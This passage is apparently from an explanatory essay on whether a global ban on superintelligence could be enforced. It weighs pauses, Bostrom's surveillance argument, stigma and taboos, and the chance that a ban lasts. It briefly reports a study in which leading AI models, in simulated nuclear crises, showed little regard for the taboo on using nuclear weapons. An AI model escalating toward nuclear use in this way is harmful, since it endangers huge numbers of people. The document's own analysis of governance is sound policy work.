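The value of the time gained by a ban also depends on how the ban ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that if chips accumulate during a pause, developers move faster afterwards. In Gan's model, racing at full speed carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A two-year joint pause with safety research cuts that to 7 per cent if the first country to finish removes the danger for everyone. If the other country instead goes on to finish with its weaker safety work, the chance is still 79 per cent.

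### Whether lasting enforcement needs pervasive surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument that some technologies would leave no alternative to mass surveillance. Under his vulnerable world hypothesis (2019), continued invention will eventually produce something that destroys civilisation unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with one another. He imagines that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in a million could not be deterred, the world would have 8,000 potential bombers. Censorship would work only temporarily at best, because others could rediscover the method.

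Governments would therefore have to stop people before they acted. Bostrom described an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimated that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He argued that governments could not build such a system overnight, so if they waited until the danger was obvious, they might be too late. He did not recommend building it, because it could entrench a tyranny.

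A way to train superintelligence on ordinary computers would closely fit his description. Enforcing a ban might require monitoring software on every computer rather than a camera around every neck, but Scher and colleagues consider even that morally undesirable.

With the invented figures above, surveillance that cut each group's yearly chance of success tenfold would raise the ban's chance of lasting thirty years from 5 to 74 per cent. Someone certain that superintelligence would kill everyone might accept almost any harm from surveillance in exchange for that improvement. Someone who put the danger at 10 per cent would expect it to raise humanity's chance of survival by only about seven percentage points. For them, a one-in-ten chance that surveillance would lead to permanent tyranny could outweigh the gain, if they thought tyranny nearly as bad as extinction.

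Surveillance also protects least against the most capable violator. A government that watches every citizen can still run a secret project of its own. Bostrom accepts that better policing does not solve conflicts between states, which in his view would require a global authority able to compel governments. Hanson (2018) replies to an early version of Bostrom's argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Another critic adds that heavy surveillance could radicalise people.

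### Stigma and shared fear

A ban would need much less surveillance if hardly anyone wanted to break it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state gains from a technology that would strip every state of its power. He thinks this shared interest may be the surest basis for cooperation. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, similarly suggests that leaders are unlikely to run a secret project if they understand that it would kill them and their families. The danger comes from leaders who see superintelligence as a strategic asset. According to the same page, algorithmic progress would probably slow if researchers who continued were shunned by colleagues and abandoned by funders.

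The strongest precedent is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because of fear of retaliation and partly because of a taboo. But people have seen pictures of Hiroshima, and there is nothing similar to show them what a superintelligence would do. A taboo on using a nuclear weapon is also easier to keep than one on research, because everyone would know at once if a country used one.

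Prestige currently works against a taboo on superintelligence. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes that chemical and biological weapons bring disgrace, while leading the world in AI brings admiration, so restraint looks like weakness. Fear of the atomic bomb also failed to produce agreement in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics eroded early support for the plan.

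Stigma may also not deter AI agents. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading AI models showed little sign of observing the taboo against using nuclear weapons. A human researcher might refuse to join a project that colleagues regard as monstrous, but a violator who uses AI agents needs very few people to join.

### Whether any ban can hold

*The Tragedy of Productivity* gives reasons to think that no combination could last. Nuclear weapons need large plants and rare materials, whereas developers can copy a model instantly and train one in secret, and the cost of entry keeps falling. The paper concludes that AI development is fundamentally unverifiable. That is close to true for sixteen chips in a spare room, but it overstates the problem for training runs that need tens of thousands of chips, because satellites can find most data centres of that size.

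Any ban with a fixed yearly chance of failure will fail eventually, but supporters need it to last only until someone has made superintelligence safe. If the total risk of a violation were 2 per cent a year, the ban would have a 55 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, compared with 4 per cent if the risk were 10 per cent a year. Keeping the yearly risk near 2 per cent would mean finding or dissuading almost every group that could break the ban, including any that a government was hiding.
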